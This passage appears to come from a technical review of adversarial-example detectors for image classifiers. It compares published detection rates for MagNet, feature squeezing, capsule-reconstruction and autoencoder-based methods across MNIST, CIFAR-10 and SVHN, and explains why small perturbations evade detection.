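Published detection rates are hard to compare because most come from different classifiers, attacks and thresholds. In *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021) removed much of that variation by running eight detectors against the same attacks. They trained one classifier for each of four image sets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (32 by 32 colour photographs of house numbers) and Tiny ImageNet (64 by 64 photographs in 200 classes). All the attacks were detector-unaware. The detection rate is the share of successful adversarial examples that the detector caught, so it excludes images that the classifier still labelled correctly.

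### The eight detectors

Three of the detectors learn from adversarial examples:

- Kernel density with uncertainty combines two measurements. One is how densely the training images of the predicted class surround the input in the classifier's internal representation. The other is how much the classifier's output varies when random units inside it are off.
- Local intrinsic dimensionality uses the distances between the input and its nearest neighbours in the classifier's internal layers. The rate at which neighbours accumulate with distance gives an estimate of how many directions the data spread in around that input.
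- Natural scene statistics are 18 numbers that describe the distribution of pixel values after an adjustment for local brightness and contrast. A classifier trained on clean images and PGD examples separates the two from these numbers.

The other five need only clean images:

- Feature squeezing simplifies the image in three ways (fewer colour levels, a median filter and a denoiser) and flags it if the class probabilities change too much.
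- MagNet, in this test, consisted only of its reconstruction-error detector.
- Network invariant checking models how clean images activate each layer of the classifier, and how the activity in one layer relates to that in the next. It flags inputs that do not fit.
- Deep neural rejection trains extra classifiers on three internal layers and flags an input if none of the classes gets a high score.
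- SFAD, which Aldahdooh and colleagues developed themselves, also uses extra classifiers on internal layers. It adds a trained option to abstain and flags disagreements with the main classifier.

Aldahdooh and colleagues retrained the kernel density and local intrinsic dimensionality detectors for every attack and every perturbation budget, using 70% of the examples for training and 30% for testing, so the detectors' false positive rates change from one attack to the next. The retraining also gave both detectors an advantage that no real defender could count on.

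### Results on CIFAR-10

The table gives detection rates in per cent for some of the attacks. An L2 budget of 0.25, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes every value by 1.2 grey levels, and a budget of 0.5 changes every value by 2.3.

| Detector | PGD, L2 0.25 | PGD, L2 0.5 | PGD, 8/255 | FGSM, 8/255 | FGSM, 16/255 | FGSM, 32/255 | DeepFool | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
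| Kernel density with uncertainty | 37.0 | 55.0 | 92.3 | 35.0 | 33.2 | 0.1 | 54.0 | 0.04 to 9.3 |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 30.5 | 78.0 | 94.4 | 53.0 | 81.2 | 94.2 | 63.6 | 0.1 to 17.7 |
| Natural scene statistics | 7.4 | 13.7 | 57.1 | 87.6 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 50.2 | 6.6 |
| Feature squeezing | 73.6 | 45.4 | 8.2 | 29.3 | 35.3 | 32.8 | 39.2 | 5.1 |
| MagNet | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 3.11 | 100 | 57.3 | 0.77 |
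| Network invariant checking | 72.2 | 97.2 | 100 | 43.6 | 58.5 | 87.3 | 84.9 | 10.1 |
| Deep neural rejection | 30.5 | 10.7 | 11.3 | 32.1 | 31.4 | 27.2 | 30.2 | 10.0 |
| SFAD | 35.0 | 11.0 | 29.5 | 67.9 | 79.9 | 92.6 | 89.6 | 10.9 |

Even at the smallest budget in the table, an L2 norm of 0.25, PGD cut the classifier's accuracy from 89.1% to 14.0%.

MagNet performed at chance on most of these attacks. It flagged 0.77% of clean images, 0.55% of PGD examples at an L2 budget of 0.25 and 0.72% of FGSM examples at 8/255. It flagged 3.11% of FGSM examples at 16/255 and all of them at 32/255. Aldahdooh and colleagues had aimed for a false positive rate of 5%, so the threshold was stricter than they intended. A looser threshold would have flagged more attacks but also more clean images, and with rates this close, it probably would not have helped MagNet tell them apart.

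The jump from 3% to 100% when the budget doubles is roughly what the g²ε² rule predicts if a few clean images have very large reconstruction errors. This can be calculated using the mean clean error of 0.00051 from Liu and colleagues, a log-normal distribution with a standard deviation of half the mean, and a removed fraction of 0.3. At a false positive rate of 0.77%, the calculated detection rates are 1.1%, 3.4% and 100% at 8, 16 and 32 grey levels. The 0.3 was chosen to fit the middle figure, and the test used different autoencoders from Liu and colleagues, so the agreement shows only that the rule is compatible with the results.

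At the same budget, MagNet detected PGD examples less often than FGSM examples, catching only 0.66% of PGD examples even at 16/255. FGSM moves nearly every value by the full budget, whereas PGD can leave many values short of the limit, so its perturbation is usually smaller in the L2 norm. This does not fully explain the difference, because on SVHN at 8/255 MagNet caught 66% of PGD examples and only 9% of FGSM examples. The two attacks also produce different patterns, and an autoencoder may remove more of one than of the other.

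### Where MagNet did better

On MNIST, MagNet detected every FGSM and PGD example with a large L-infinity budget (32/255 or more), at a false positive rate of 0.2%. Its detection rate for PGD examples with an L2 budget fell from 93% at a budget of 2.0 to 61% at 1.5 and 11% at 1.0. On a 28 by 28 image, an L2 change of 1.0 still amounts to nine grey levels per pixel if spread evenly.

SVHN is a better exception because many of its budgets were the same as those for CIFAR-10. MagNet caught 25% of PGD examples at an L2 budget of 0.5 and 7.7% at 0.3125, or about 1.4 grey levels per value. Both rates are well above its false positive rate of 0.49%. Aldahdooh and colleagues attribute MagNet's success on MNIST and SVHN to larger distortions. That explains the MNIST result but not the SVHN result, given the shared budgets. A more likely reason for SVHN is that close-up pictures of house numbers contain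 less fine detail than photographs of animals and vehicles, so clean images have smaller or more uniform reconstruction errors.

MagNet also caught 57% of DeepFool examples on CIFAR-10, but the perturbations were probably not small, even though DeepFool is a minimum-norm attack. If they were, the result would contradict the rest of MagNet's row in the table. MagNet missed 97% of FGSM examples at 16/255, so it seems unlikely to have caught most of a set of much smaller perturbations. Cinà and colleagues found that a widely used implementation of DeepFool often ends far from the true minimum.

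Another result from the same test supports the same conclusion. Aldahdooh and colleagues also computed attacks on a second, similar network and applied the resulting images to the original one. MagNet caught 90% of the DeepFool examples that still fooled the original network. These examples probably had unusually large perturbations, because a perturbation that only just fools one network will rarely fool another.

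### Why feature squeezing gets worse as the budget grows

Feature squeezing detected 73.6% of PGD examples at an L2 budget of 0.25, 45.4% at 0.5 and 8.2% at 8/255. At 16/255 it detected 0.2% and had a false positive rate of 5.1%, so it flagged clean images at about 25 times the rate of adversarial ones.

This detector measures how stable the classifier's answer is, and a stronger attack makes the wrong answer more stable. PGD with an L2 budget of 0.25 often ends just past the decision boundary, so squeezing restores the correct answer and the class probabilities change sharply. At 8/255, the attack can lose half of its perturbation and still succeed, in which case the classifier gives the same wrong answer with almost the same confidence before and after squeezing. The classifier's answers on many clean images are less stable than this, so the detector does worse than chance at 16/255.

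This reasoning suggests that minimum-norm attacks should be the easiest to catch, yet feature squeezing caught only 39% of DeepFool examples. Oversized DeepFool perturbations would explain some of that. The detector's measure of change may also contribute. It sums the absolute differences between the class probabilities before and after squeezing, which come to 2 when the classifier switches from complete confidence in one class to another. An example on the boundary has its probability split between two classes, so restoring the correct answer gives a total of only about 1. If some clean images also change that much, the threshold will be too high to catch the example.

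Deep neural rejection and SFAD had their worst results at intermediate budgets. SFAD caught 35% of PGD examples at an L2 budget of 0.25, 11% at 0.5, 29% at 8/255 and 53% at 16/255. Its false positive rate was 10.9%, so the result at 0.5 is no better than chance. Both methods flag inputs that their extra classifiers label with low confidence. Confidence is low after a weak attack and rises when the attack is somewhat stronger. Detection may recover under very strong attacks because they push the internal layers into states that clean images never produce.

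### Detectors that use the classifier's internal layers

The local intrinsic dimensionality detector caught 30.5% of attacks at an L2 budget of 0.25 and 78.0% at 0.5, while wrongly flagging 16.8% and 17.7% of clean images. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold with 5% false positives would catch about 12% and 52% of these attacks. Aldahdooh and colleagues attribute the weak result to the training data, because very slightly perturbed images lie so close to clean ones that the detector cannot learn a clear boundary. Against PGD with a small L1 budget, which limits the sum of all the changes, the detector flagged no images, clean or adversarial.

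The kernel density detector had the same problem with some attacks. It detected 0.1% of FGSM examples at 32/255 with a false positive rate of 0.04%, so it was classifying nearly every input as clean. The low detection rate reflects a failed training run and is little evidence of how hard the perturbation is to detect.

Network invariant checking had the best average on CIFAR-10. It caught 72% of PGD examples at an L2 budget of 0.25, 97% at 0.5 and 100% at 8/255, but its false positive rate was about 10% on every image set. Under the same bell-curve assumption, lowering that rate to 1% would reduce the 72% to about 32%. The method was weaker against FGSM, catching only 44% at 8/255.

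On Tiny ImageNet, network invariant checking caught 100% of the examples from every attack, including one that altered only a few pixels. This is surprising because the method missed more than half of the examples from one attack on CIFAR-10, and Aldahdooh and colleagues do not explain it. They mention that an earlier test on full-size ImageNet photographs gave a false positive rate of 14.6%. Another laboratory should repeat the Tiny ImageNet result before anyone relies on it.

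The performance of these detectors depends on more than the size of the perturbation. For PGD at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, switching to attacks computed on a second network, with the same budget, cut the detection rate of local intrinsic dimensionality from 94% to 3% and that of kernel density from 92% to 2%. Feature squeezing improved from 8% to 46%. An attacker who optimises against a different network has less control over how far the target network goes wrong, so transferred errors are probably less confident. That would hurt local intrinsic dimensionality and kernel density, which did well on confident errors, and help feature squeezing, which depends on unstable answers. Aldahdooh and colleagues did not run network invariant checking on transferred attacks because it was too slow.

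### MagNet's published results and the dip in the middle

MagNet's original results look much better than 0.55%. On CIFAR-10, Meng and Chen reported that MagNet raised accuracy under an iterative attack from 18.4% to 76.3% at an L2 budget of 0.25, and from 6.6% to 83.3% at a budget of 0.5. Accuracy rose from 0% to 93.7% against the L2 Carlini-Wagner attack and from 4.5% to 93.4% against DeepFool.

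Besides its detectors, MagNet has a reformer, an autoencoder that reconstructs the image before it reaches the classifier. Meng and Chen counted a success if any detector rejected the image or if the classifier labelled the reconstructed image correctly, so their figures measure more than detection. Aldahdooh and colleagues tested neither the reformer nor the two detectors that compare the classifier's outputs.

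The two papers also calculate their percentages over different sets of images. Meng and Chen's 76.3% includes images on which the attack had failed. Even if MagNet handled all of those correctly, it must also have correctly handled at least 71% of the images that did fool the undefended classifier. If the reconstruction-error detector was as weak at this budget as it was for Aldahdooh and colleagues, the other parts of MagNet handled nearly all of that 71%. The full system also lowered accuracy on clean images from 90.6% to 86.8%.

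MagNet's perfect score against an iterative MNIST attack that Meng and Chen list at ε = 0.01, or 2.6 grey levels, is weak evidence that it can handle changes that small. The attack cut their classifier's accuracy to 72%, while the compact network in *Evasion Attacks* kept 97.58% accuracy at twice that budget. A well-trained MNIST classifier should not be so fragile, so the listed value may be the size of a single step or use a different scale.

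Meng and Chen did separate the contributions of the detectors and the reformer in one experiment, which ran the L2 Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10 with confidence settings (κ) from 0 to 100. At low confidence the perturbation is small, and the reformer usually restores the correct answer. At high confidence the reformer fails, but the perturbation is large enough for the detectors to reject the image. At intermediate confidence, the reformer has begun to fail but the detectors are not yet effective, so overall accuracy dips. Accuracy stayed above 80%, but Meng and Chen called the dip a window of opportunity for the attacker. On MNIST, accuracy stayed above 99% with no visible dip.

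They narrowed the gap by using two versions of the output comparison, each of which divides the classifier's logits by a number called the temperature before turning them into probabilities. Without this step, a confident classifier gives one class a probability so close to 1 that the comparison shows almost no change. A low temperature worked better on low-confidence attacks and a high one on high-confidence attacks, so the CIFAR-10 system used temperatures of 10 and 40.

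### Training a detector on small perturbations

In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen et al. (2017) got much better results at small budgets by training a detector on adversarial examples. They attached a small network to a middle layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier and trained it to distinguish clean images from adversarial examples from one attack. The L-infinity budgets were one to four grey levels. The L2 budgets were 20 to 80 on a 0-to-255 pixel scale, which is only 0.4 to 1.4 grey levels per value when spread evenly.

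The detector was more than 80% accurate for every attack that reduced the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and more than 90% accurate for those that reduced it below 10%. Chance was 50%, because the test set contained equal numbers of clean and perturbed images. An accuracy of 80% could mean that the detector catches 80% of attacks but also flags 20% of clean images, so these results do not show that it would work at the false positive rates MagNet's designers required. The test set also included perturbed images that had failed to fool the classifier.

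Even so, the contrast with reconstruction error is large. Metzen and colleagues suggest that attacks tend to push images towards a nearby decision boundary in a consistent way. A trained network can learn to recognise these directions, whereas reconstruction error adds up changes in all directions, most of them unrelated to the attack.

A detector's performance depends heavily on the perturbation budget used in training. On CIFAR-10, detectors trained on large perturbations did badly on small ones, while those trained on small perturbations worked reasonably well on large ones. This suggests that a defender should train on the smallest budget of interest. However, Meng and Chen pointed out in their review of this work that detectors trained on slight perturbations also flagged many clean images.

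Training on small perturbations can also fail outright. In a second experiment, Metzen and colleagues used full-size photographs from ten ImageNet classes. Most detectors were at least 85% accurate, but one, trained on an iterative attack with an L2 budget of 400, did no better than chance. That budget is about one grey level per value at the network's usual input size of 224 by 224. A detector trained on the same attack with three times the budget was 78% accurate on the smaller perturbations, so they were detectable and the first detector had failed to learn how. The larger perturbations may have given the training process a clearer signal to start from.

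Detectors also transferred unevenly between attacks. On ImageNet, a detector trained on FGSM was 89% accurate on FGSM but 61% accurate on the L2 version of DeepFool. One trained on that version of DeepFool was between 81% and 88% accurate on all five attacks. The detector trained on the subtler attack generalized better, at least to attacks that were not designed to evade it.

### Measuring noise in the image itself

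Several detectors check the image for added noise without using the classifier. One such method, based on natural scene statistics, caught 7.4% of PGD examples on CIFAR-10 at an L2 budget of 0.25, with 6.6% false positives. It caught 57% at 8/255 and 93% at 16/255. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, and attacks tend to disturb that regularity, but a perturbation of one grey level disturbs it very little.

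In *Detecting Adversarial Examples*, Schöttle, Schlögl and colleagues (2018) borrowed a method from steganalysis, the search for messages hidden in images. A filter predicts each pixel from its eight neighbours, and the detector's score is the average difference between the real and predicted values, with more weight given to smooth areas. They set the threshold at the highest score among 50,000 clean MNIST training digits, and the detector raised no false alarms in their tests. They used PGD to attack two networks, one trained normally and one trained on adversarial examples (adversarial training).

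| Budget ε | In grey levels | Detected, ordinary network | Detected, adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 13 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.10 | 26 | 52.9% | 0% |
| 0.15 | 38 | 98.2% | 0.1% |
| 0.20 | 51 | 100% | 0.9% |
| 0.30 | 77 | 100% | 4.7% |
| 0.40 | 102 | 100% | 84.8% |

For the ordinary network, the detector went from useless to nearly perfect as the budget tripled. For the adversarially trained network, the same improvement required budgets several times as large. Schöttle and colleagues found that attacks on this network change more pixels in a uniform way, so each pixel can still be predicted fairly well from its neighbours. A detection threshold measured on one classifier may therefore be badly wrong for another, even when the images, the attack and the budget are the same.

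The combined system was more reliable than you would expect from either column. When the classifier handled every image that the detector let through, accuracy never fell below 50% with the ordinary network or below 96% with the adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained classifier resists small perturbations and the detector catches large ones, so together they leave much less of a gap at intermediate sizes. These results are all from MNIST, where blank backgrounds make added noise unusually easy to find.

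Kumar (2018), in *A general metric for identifying adversarial images*, treated each colour channel as a matrix and calculated its singular values, which measure the strength of the simple patterns that add up to the image. In ordinary pictures, a few patterns are strong and the rest are weak. Noise changes the weak ones by a much larger proportion, so Kumar summed the squares of the small singular values and flagged any image whose total fell in the lowest or highest 5% of totals for clean images, which fixes the false positive rate at about 10%.

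At ε = 0.01, the measure caught 100% of MNIST attacks and 90% of CIFAR-10 attacks, with the same results for FGSM, PGD and a third attack. It failed against FGSM at ε = 0.0001. Kumar explains that the signal grows with ε², like the rise in an autoencoder's reconstruction error, so a budget 100 times smaller produces a signal 10,000 times weaker. A change of 0.0001 is also a small fraction of a grey level. The results omit the budgets of most interest, 1/255 (0.0039) and 2/255 (0.0078), which lie between 0.0001 and 0.01. The CIFAR-10 detection rate also fell to about 80% at ε = 0.3, although a stronger signal should make detection easier, and Kumar does not explain the drop.

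A more recent detector of this type has been tested even less. *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations* (Corbino, 2026) divides an image's total squared gradient, a measure of how sharply brightness changes between neighbouring pixels, by the sum of its squared pixel values. On a standard photograph of peppers at ε = 16/255, FGSM raised this ratio to 4.1 to 5.0 times its clean value, and PGD to 1.9 to 2.2 times. A smooth perturbation with the same maximum change left the ratio within 1% of its clean value.

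That result comes from one image at one fairly large budget, with no measured false positive rate. If the added gradient energy grows in proportion to ε², the increase at 2/255 would be about 5% to 6% for FGSM and less than 2% for PGD. At 1/255, the increases would be a quarter as large. Gradient energy varies far more than this between clean photographs, as does reconstruction error.

People also seem to struggle to detect very small perturbations. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), human observers recognised perturbed images more than 80% of the time when the perturbation budget was 8/255, but did poorly at the smallest budgets.

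### How well results carry over between tests

*ML-LOO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) tested some of the same detectors on other networks and got very different figures. Its own method blanks out one pixel at a time and records how much the probability of the predicted class changes. These changes serve as importance scores, which are more spread out for adversarial images than for clean ones. ML-LOO repeats the measurement for units in the middle layers and uses a trained classifier to combine the results.

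The table gives the share of Carlini-Wagner examples that each detector caught at a false positive rate of 5%. All the examples come from residual networks, a common design for image classifiers. The third detector measures how far the activations in the network's internal layers are from the average for each class, adjusting for the spread of the data.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
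| Kernel density with uncertainty | 9% | 16% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 98% | 1% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 95% | 52% |
| ML-LOO | 98% | 70% |

CIFAR-100 has the same kind of small photographs as CIFAR-10 but sorts them into 100 classes. Local intrinsic dimensionality was almost perfect on CIFAR-10 and worse than chance on CIFAR-100. Aldahdooh and colleagues measured a detection rate of only 65% for this detector on CIFAR-10, with 21% false positives, against an L-infinity version of the Carlini-Wagner attack. They used a different classifier and a different norm from the near-perfect result, and either could account for some of the gap. With differences this large, a defender can infer little from a single detection rate for small perturbations about how the same method will perform on another classifier.

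Yang and colleagues also mixed adversarial examples of different confidence levels, as a real attacker might. Detectors based on kernel density, local intrinsic dimensionality and Mahalanobis distance all did poorly on the mixture. A detector trained on one kind of example learns where that kind falls in the classifier's layers, and changing the attacker's confidence setting moves the examples elsewhere. To address this, Yang and colleagues added the middle layers to their own method. Those layers still showed signs of uncertainty when the final output was confident.

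Tests from 2025 and 2026 across a range of perturbation sizes show the same opposing trends. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) describes a detector with two component scores and tests it on CIFAR-10 at budgets from 0.01 to 0.10, or about 3 to 26 grey levels. As the budget grew, one score generally became more accurate and the other often became less accurate. A combination of the two varied less than either. For systems that locate objects in photographs, *Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations* (2026) reports a detection AUC of 100% for three of four attacks at a strength of 4 or more. Detection of ordinary image disturbances was close to chance at a strength of 2 or less, but these disturbances did not reduce the system's accuracy.

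Small perturbations can be easier to detect than large ones. The clearest example is *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), whose detectors caught nearly 100% of attacks with small L2 budgets and are expected to miss some with large ones. On MNIST they caught every attack, and they wrongly flagged under 3% of clean digits for L2 budgets up to 0.2. Covering larger budgets raised that rate to about 17% at a budget of 1.0 and 80% at 3.0.

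## Does a different kind of autoencoder solve the problem?

An obvious change is to narrow the autoencoder's internal representation. A wide representation lets the autoencoder copy the perturbation into its output, so the perturbation cancels when the output is subtracted from the input. Narrowing the representation prevents this, but it also discards detail from clean images, which makes their reconstruction errors larger and more varied.

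The trade-off is easy to calculate for a linear autoencoder. If it compresses an image of d values to k numbers and the perturbation points in a random direction, the removed fraction g is typically √(1 − k/d). For a CIFAR-10 image (d = 3,072), g is 0.2 with a representation of 2,950 numbers and 0.98 with one of 128. Narrowing the representation further adds almost nothing to the signal, because g can't exceed 1 here, but the clean error keeps growing.

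That growth can cancel the benefit. If the narrow autoencoder is typically wrong by 18 grey levels per value instead of six, and its clean errors still have a spread of half their mean, the simple model used earlier, with g = 1, gives an AUC of about 0.61 at a budget of 8/255, down from above 0.99. At 2/255 the AUC is 0.51.

In *Adversarial Defense Using Latent Anomaly Detection and Image Purification*, Matsumura, Tarutani and Miyaji (2026) compressed each CIFAR-10 image to 128 numbers and trained a classifier on the reconstructions. Its accuracy on clean images was 79% with one type of autoencoder and 74% with another, compared with 94% for a classifier that used the original images. The narrow representation may not account for the whole drop in accuracy, because their training also pulled the codes of each class together.

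### Variational and denoising training

A variational autoencoder adds noise to the internal code. For each number in the code, the encoder produces a mean and a variance, and the decoder receives a random draw from that distribution. A second term in the training loss pulls these distributions towards a standard normal one. The noise usually destroys fine detail, so the reconstructions tend to be smooth and contain little of the perturbation. Denoising training, which MagNet already uses, has a similar effect.

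Both methods can raise g, but neither changes what the detector measures. Even when g is 1, a change of one grey level adds very little to the error on a typical CIFAR-10 photograph. A bigger signal requires the reconstruction to change more than the input did.

Kalaria, Hazra and Chakrabarti (2021) compared several designs on MNIST in *Detecting Adversaries, yet Faltering to Noise*. Against FGSM with an L2 budget of 1.5, or about 14 grey levels per value, MagNet's ordinary autoencoder had an AUC of 0.84 and a variational one had 0.60. The variational autoencoder was also more likely to mistake random noise for an attack. These results give no sign that the noise added in variational training helps, though they aren't a clean test because the networks differed in other ways too. Kalaria and colleagues' own design, which also uses the classifier's prediction, had an AUC of 0.95.

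### Rebuilding the input as the predicted class

Suppose an attacker changes a picture of a 4 too slightly for anyone to see, and the classifier labels it a 9. A network that reconstructs the input as the predicted digit will draw a 9, which won't match the input. The mismatch comes from the difference between a 4 and a 9, so it can be large even if the perturbation is tiny. If 50 pixels are ink in one picture and blank in the other, the L2 distance between the pictures is at least 7. By comparison, changing every pixel of an MNIST digit by one grey level gives an L2 distance of only 0.11.

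In *DARCCC*, Frosst, Sabour and Hinton (2018) built such a detector from a capsule network, a classifier in which each class has a group of units, called a capsule, that outputs a vector. The vector's length indicates whether the class is present, and its values describe properties of the object, such as the slant of a digit. The network sets every capsule except the predicted class's capsule to zero and passes the result to a decoder, which reconstructs the image. The detector flags the input if it differs too much from the reconstruction.

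Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2019) tested the idea in *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions*, using three networks with equal numbers of parameters. The first was a capsule network, and the second was an ordinary convolutional network with its last hidden layer divided into one group of units per class, so that the decoder could again use only the winning group. The third gave the decoder the whole layer, which makes it a good control for the effect of conditioning on the predicted class. They set each threshold to flag 5% of clean validation images.

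The table shows the undetected rate, the percentage of all test images on which the attack both fooled the classifier and escaped detection. For every attack, any wrong class counted as fooling the classifier. PGD had a budget of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.1 (about 26 grey levels) on SVHN and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing.

| Images | Attack | Capsule network | Convolutional, winning class only | Convolutional, whole layer |
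|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | PGD | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MNIST | Carlini-Wagner | 19 | 28 | 63 |
| MNIST | PGD aimed at the detector | 37.9 | 87.7 | 70.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | PGD | 51 | 24 | 34 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Carlini-Wagner | 68 | 72 | 87 |
| Fashion-MNIST | PGD aimed at the detector | 75.5 | 86.0 | 90.0 |
| SVHN | PGD | 68 | 89 | 92 |
| SVHN | Carlini-Wagner | 94 | 90 | 95 |
| SVHN | PGD aimed at the detector | 97.5 | 99.5 | 99.9 |

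Qin and colleagues did not test PGD at small budgets, so their closest test of small perturbations is the Carlini-Wagner attack. It fooled every network on every image, so the detection rate is 100% minus the undetected rate. On MNIST, restricting the decoder to the winning class raised the convolutional network's detection rate from 37% to 72%, which is strong evidence that the class mismatch helps. On SVHN, the three detectors caught 5% to 10% of the attacks, at or barely above their false positive rate.

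Detection also depends on which wrong class the attack aims for. When the Carlini-Wagner attack had to reach a class picked at random, the capsule network missed only 2% on MNIST, compared with 19% when any wrong class was allowed. The easiest wrong class is probably one that resembles the original, like a 9 for a 4, so its reconstruction fits the input fairly well.

### The attack on the capsule detector

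Qin and colleagues also designed an attack for their own detector. Each iteration takes an FGSM step against the classifier, then moves the image closer to the reconstruction of whatever class the network now predicts. A weight β sets the balance between the two steps, and they tuned it for each network to maximize the undetected rate.

On MNIST, the capsule network's undetected rate rose from 0% to 37.9%. The convolutional networks did much worse, and restricting the decoder to the winning class no longer helped. The network with that restriction had an undetected rate of 87.7%, compared with 70.5% for the one that used the whole layer. On SVHN, all three detectors failed almost completely.

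Qin and colleagues point out that many of the successful attacks on the capsule network produced images that look like the new class. On Fashion-MNIST, for example, the attack could turn an ankle boot into a sandal or a sneaker but into almost nothing else. If a person would also see a sneaker, the input is arguably no longer adversarial, and a detector that accepts it has made no mistake. They acknowledge that other successful examples still looked like the original. The budget of about 25 grey levels also gave the attacker plenty of room to redraw an image. This kind of attack could be harder with a budget of one or two grey levels, but these experiments don't test that.

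They also doubted that the method would scale to CIFAR-10 or ImageNet without changes. Two photographs of the same kind of object can be very far apart pixel by pixel, and a code that describes a dog need not describe the garden behind it. *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks* (2020) adds capsules for the background, which the decoder receives along with the predicted class. During training, it also feeds the reconstruction back into the classifier and adds a penalty if the class changes. This pushes the decoder to produce a recognisable member of the predicted class.

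### The conditional variational autoencoder

Kalaria and colleagues tried class-conditional reconstruction on CIFAR-10. Their autoencoder has a separate encoder and decoder for each class, and the classifier's prediction selects the pair that processes the image. If the classifier labels an altered cat image "dog", the pair trained only on dog images has to reconstruct a cat. The detector flags an input if its squared reconstruction error ranks too high among those of the clean training images.

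| Change to CIFAR-10 images | Size | Share misclassified | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | up to 8/255 | 9.4% | 0.51 |
| FGSM | L2 norm of 1 | 34.2% | 0.63 |
| DeepFool | not stated | 93.9% | 0.75 |
| PGD | 8/255 | 99.2% | 0.78 |
| Carlini-Wagner | not stated | 100% | 0.86 |
| FGSM | 8/255 | 40.0% | 0.91 |

The low AUC for random noise is a strength, because it means the detector doesn't flag grainy photographs as attacks. Noise rarely changes the classifier's answer, so the autoencoder usually receives the right class (the network misclassified 8.9% of images even without added noise).

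Random noise also serves as a control. Noise drawn uniformly from −8/255 to 8/255 has a mean square of 0.00033, so it changes the pixels by almost the same amount as an FGSM perturbation with an L2 norm of 1. The AUC is 0.51 for the noise and 0.63 for FGSM, so the wrong label probably accounts for most of the difference. This assumes that the AUCs cover only images that fooled the classifier, as Kalaria and colleagues' plots of the errors do. An AUC of 0.91 for FGSM at 8/255 would hardly be possible otherwise, since 60% of those images kept their correct label.

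An AUC of 0.63 is disappointing for a method whose signal should not depend on the size of the perturbation. It is probably this low because autoencoders don't distinguish well between the subjects of CIFAR-10 photographs. Schneider and colleagues' dog-trained autoencoders reproduced cats nearly as well as dogs, so processing a cat as a dog probably distorts the image little. On MNIST, where a wrong digit is easy to detect, Kalaria and colleagues' AUCs for the same attacks ranged from 0.95 to 0.99.

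It is less clear why FGSM at 8/255 did so much better. The mean square of its perturbation is three times that of the noise, which by itself should raise the AUC only slightly. In their detector-unaware experiments on CIFAR-10, Kalaria and colleagues tested no L-infinity budget below 8/255. They also don't give the sizes of the Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool perturbations, so the AUCs for those attacks can't show how well the detector handles smaller perturbations.

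### Autoencoders on the classifier's hidden layers

Another way to get a larger signal is to measure it in the classifier's hidden layers, where the attack has had more effect. In *Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders*, Wójcik, Morawiecki and colleagues (2020) left the classifier unchanged and trained separate autoencoders on the outputs of several hidden layers. Each autoencoder gives two numbers, the reconstruction error of the layer's activations and the length of the internal code vector. A final detector combines the numbers from all the layers.

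They expect a larger signal because each layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. If ten layers each stretched a change by a factor of 1.5, the change would end up about 58 times larger. Real networks rarely stretch the same change by the maximum at every layer, and they also stretch natural differences between clean images. But an attacker searches for a direction in which the network is unusually sensitive, so an adversarial perturbation should grow more than most changes of its size.

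The experiments partly support this. FGSM examples stood out in the early layers, while DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner examples often looked normal until the last layers. The table gives CIFAR-10 AUCs for two versions of the detector, one trained only on clean images and the other trained on examples of the attack it would face.

| Classifier | Training data | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
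|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | Clean images only | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| DenseNet | With attack examples | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| ResNet | Clean images only | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| ResNet | With attack examples | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

The hidden layers clearly contain evidence of minimum-norm attacks, but a detector that wasn't trained on such attacks uses that evidence poorly. Wójcik and colleagues took their perturbation budgets from earlier work without listing them, and they did not report how detection rates change as the budget shrinks. They did vary the number of PGD iterations and were surprised to find that attacks with fewer iterations were harder to detect. This may be because additional iterations push the hidden layers further from their normal state.

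### Reconstructing the image from the classifier's features

Liu, Yi and colleagues (2021), in *DAFAR*, attached a decoder to the classifier's feature layers and trained the two together, so the classifier also serves as the encoder. An attack that disturbs the features should then spoil the reconstruction too. On 1,000 MNIST digits, FGSM at ε = 0.3 moved the features by an average L2 distance of 103, compared with 63 for random noise.

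DAFAR trains a second autoencoder to reproduce the difference images (input minus reconstruction) of clean data. It flags an input if this autoencoder reproduces its difference image badly, instead of setting a threshold on the size of the reconstruction error. It can therefore detect an attack that leaves an unusual pattern in the difference image, even if the error is no larger than normal.

On MNIST, DAFAR caught every FGSM example at every budget tested, with 0.16% false positives. On CIFAR-10, it caught all of them at most budgets but fewer when the perturbation was very small, with 3.49% false positives. Liu, Yi and colleagues showed these results only as curves, and acknowledge that no fixed threshold on the reconstruction error separates weak attacks from clean images. They recommend an image filter for the attacks that DAFAR misses.

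The architecture may explain some of the weakness. If the convolutions keep the image's resolution, as they usually do, the CIFAR-10 decoder receives 12,288 numbers, four times as many as the image contains. It could therefore learn to copy fine detail, including a weak perturbation.

### Scanning an autoencoder's activations

Cintas, Speakman and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks via Subset Scanning of Autoencoder Activations and Reconstruction Error*, kept an ordinary autoencoder and replaced the average error with a search for an unusual group of units:

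1. Record how strongly each unit in a layer responds to 7,000 clean images.
2. For a new image, give each unit a p-value, which is roughly the share of clean images that activated it at least as strongly.
3. Sort the units by p-value and find the group whose p-values are most surprisingly small as a whole.
4. Use that group's score as the image's anomaly score.

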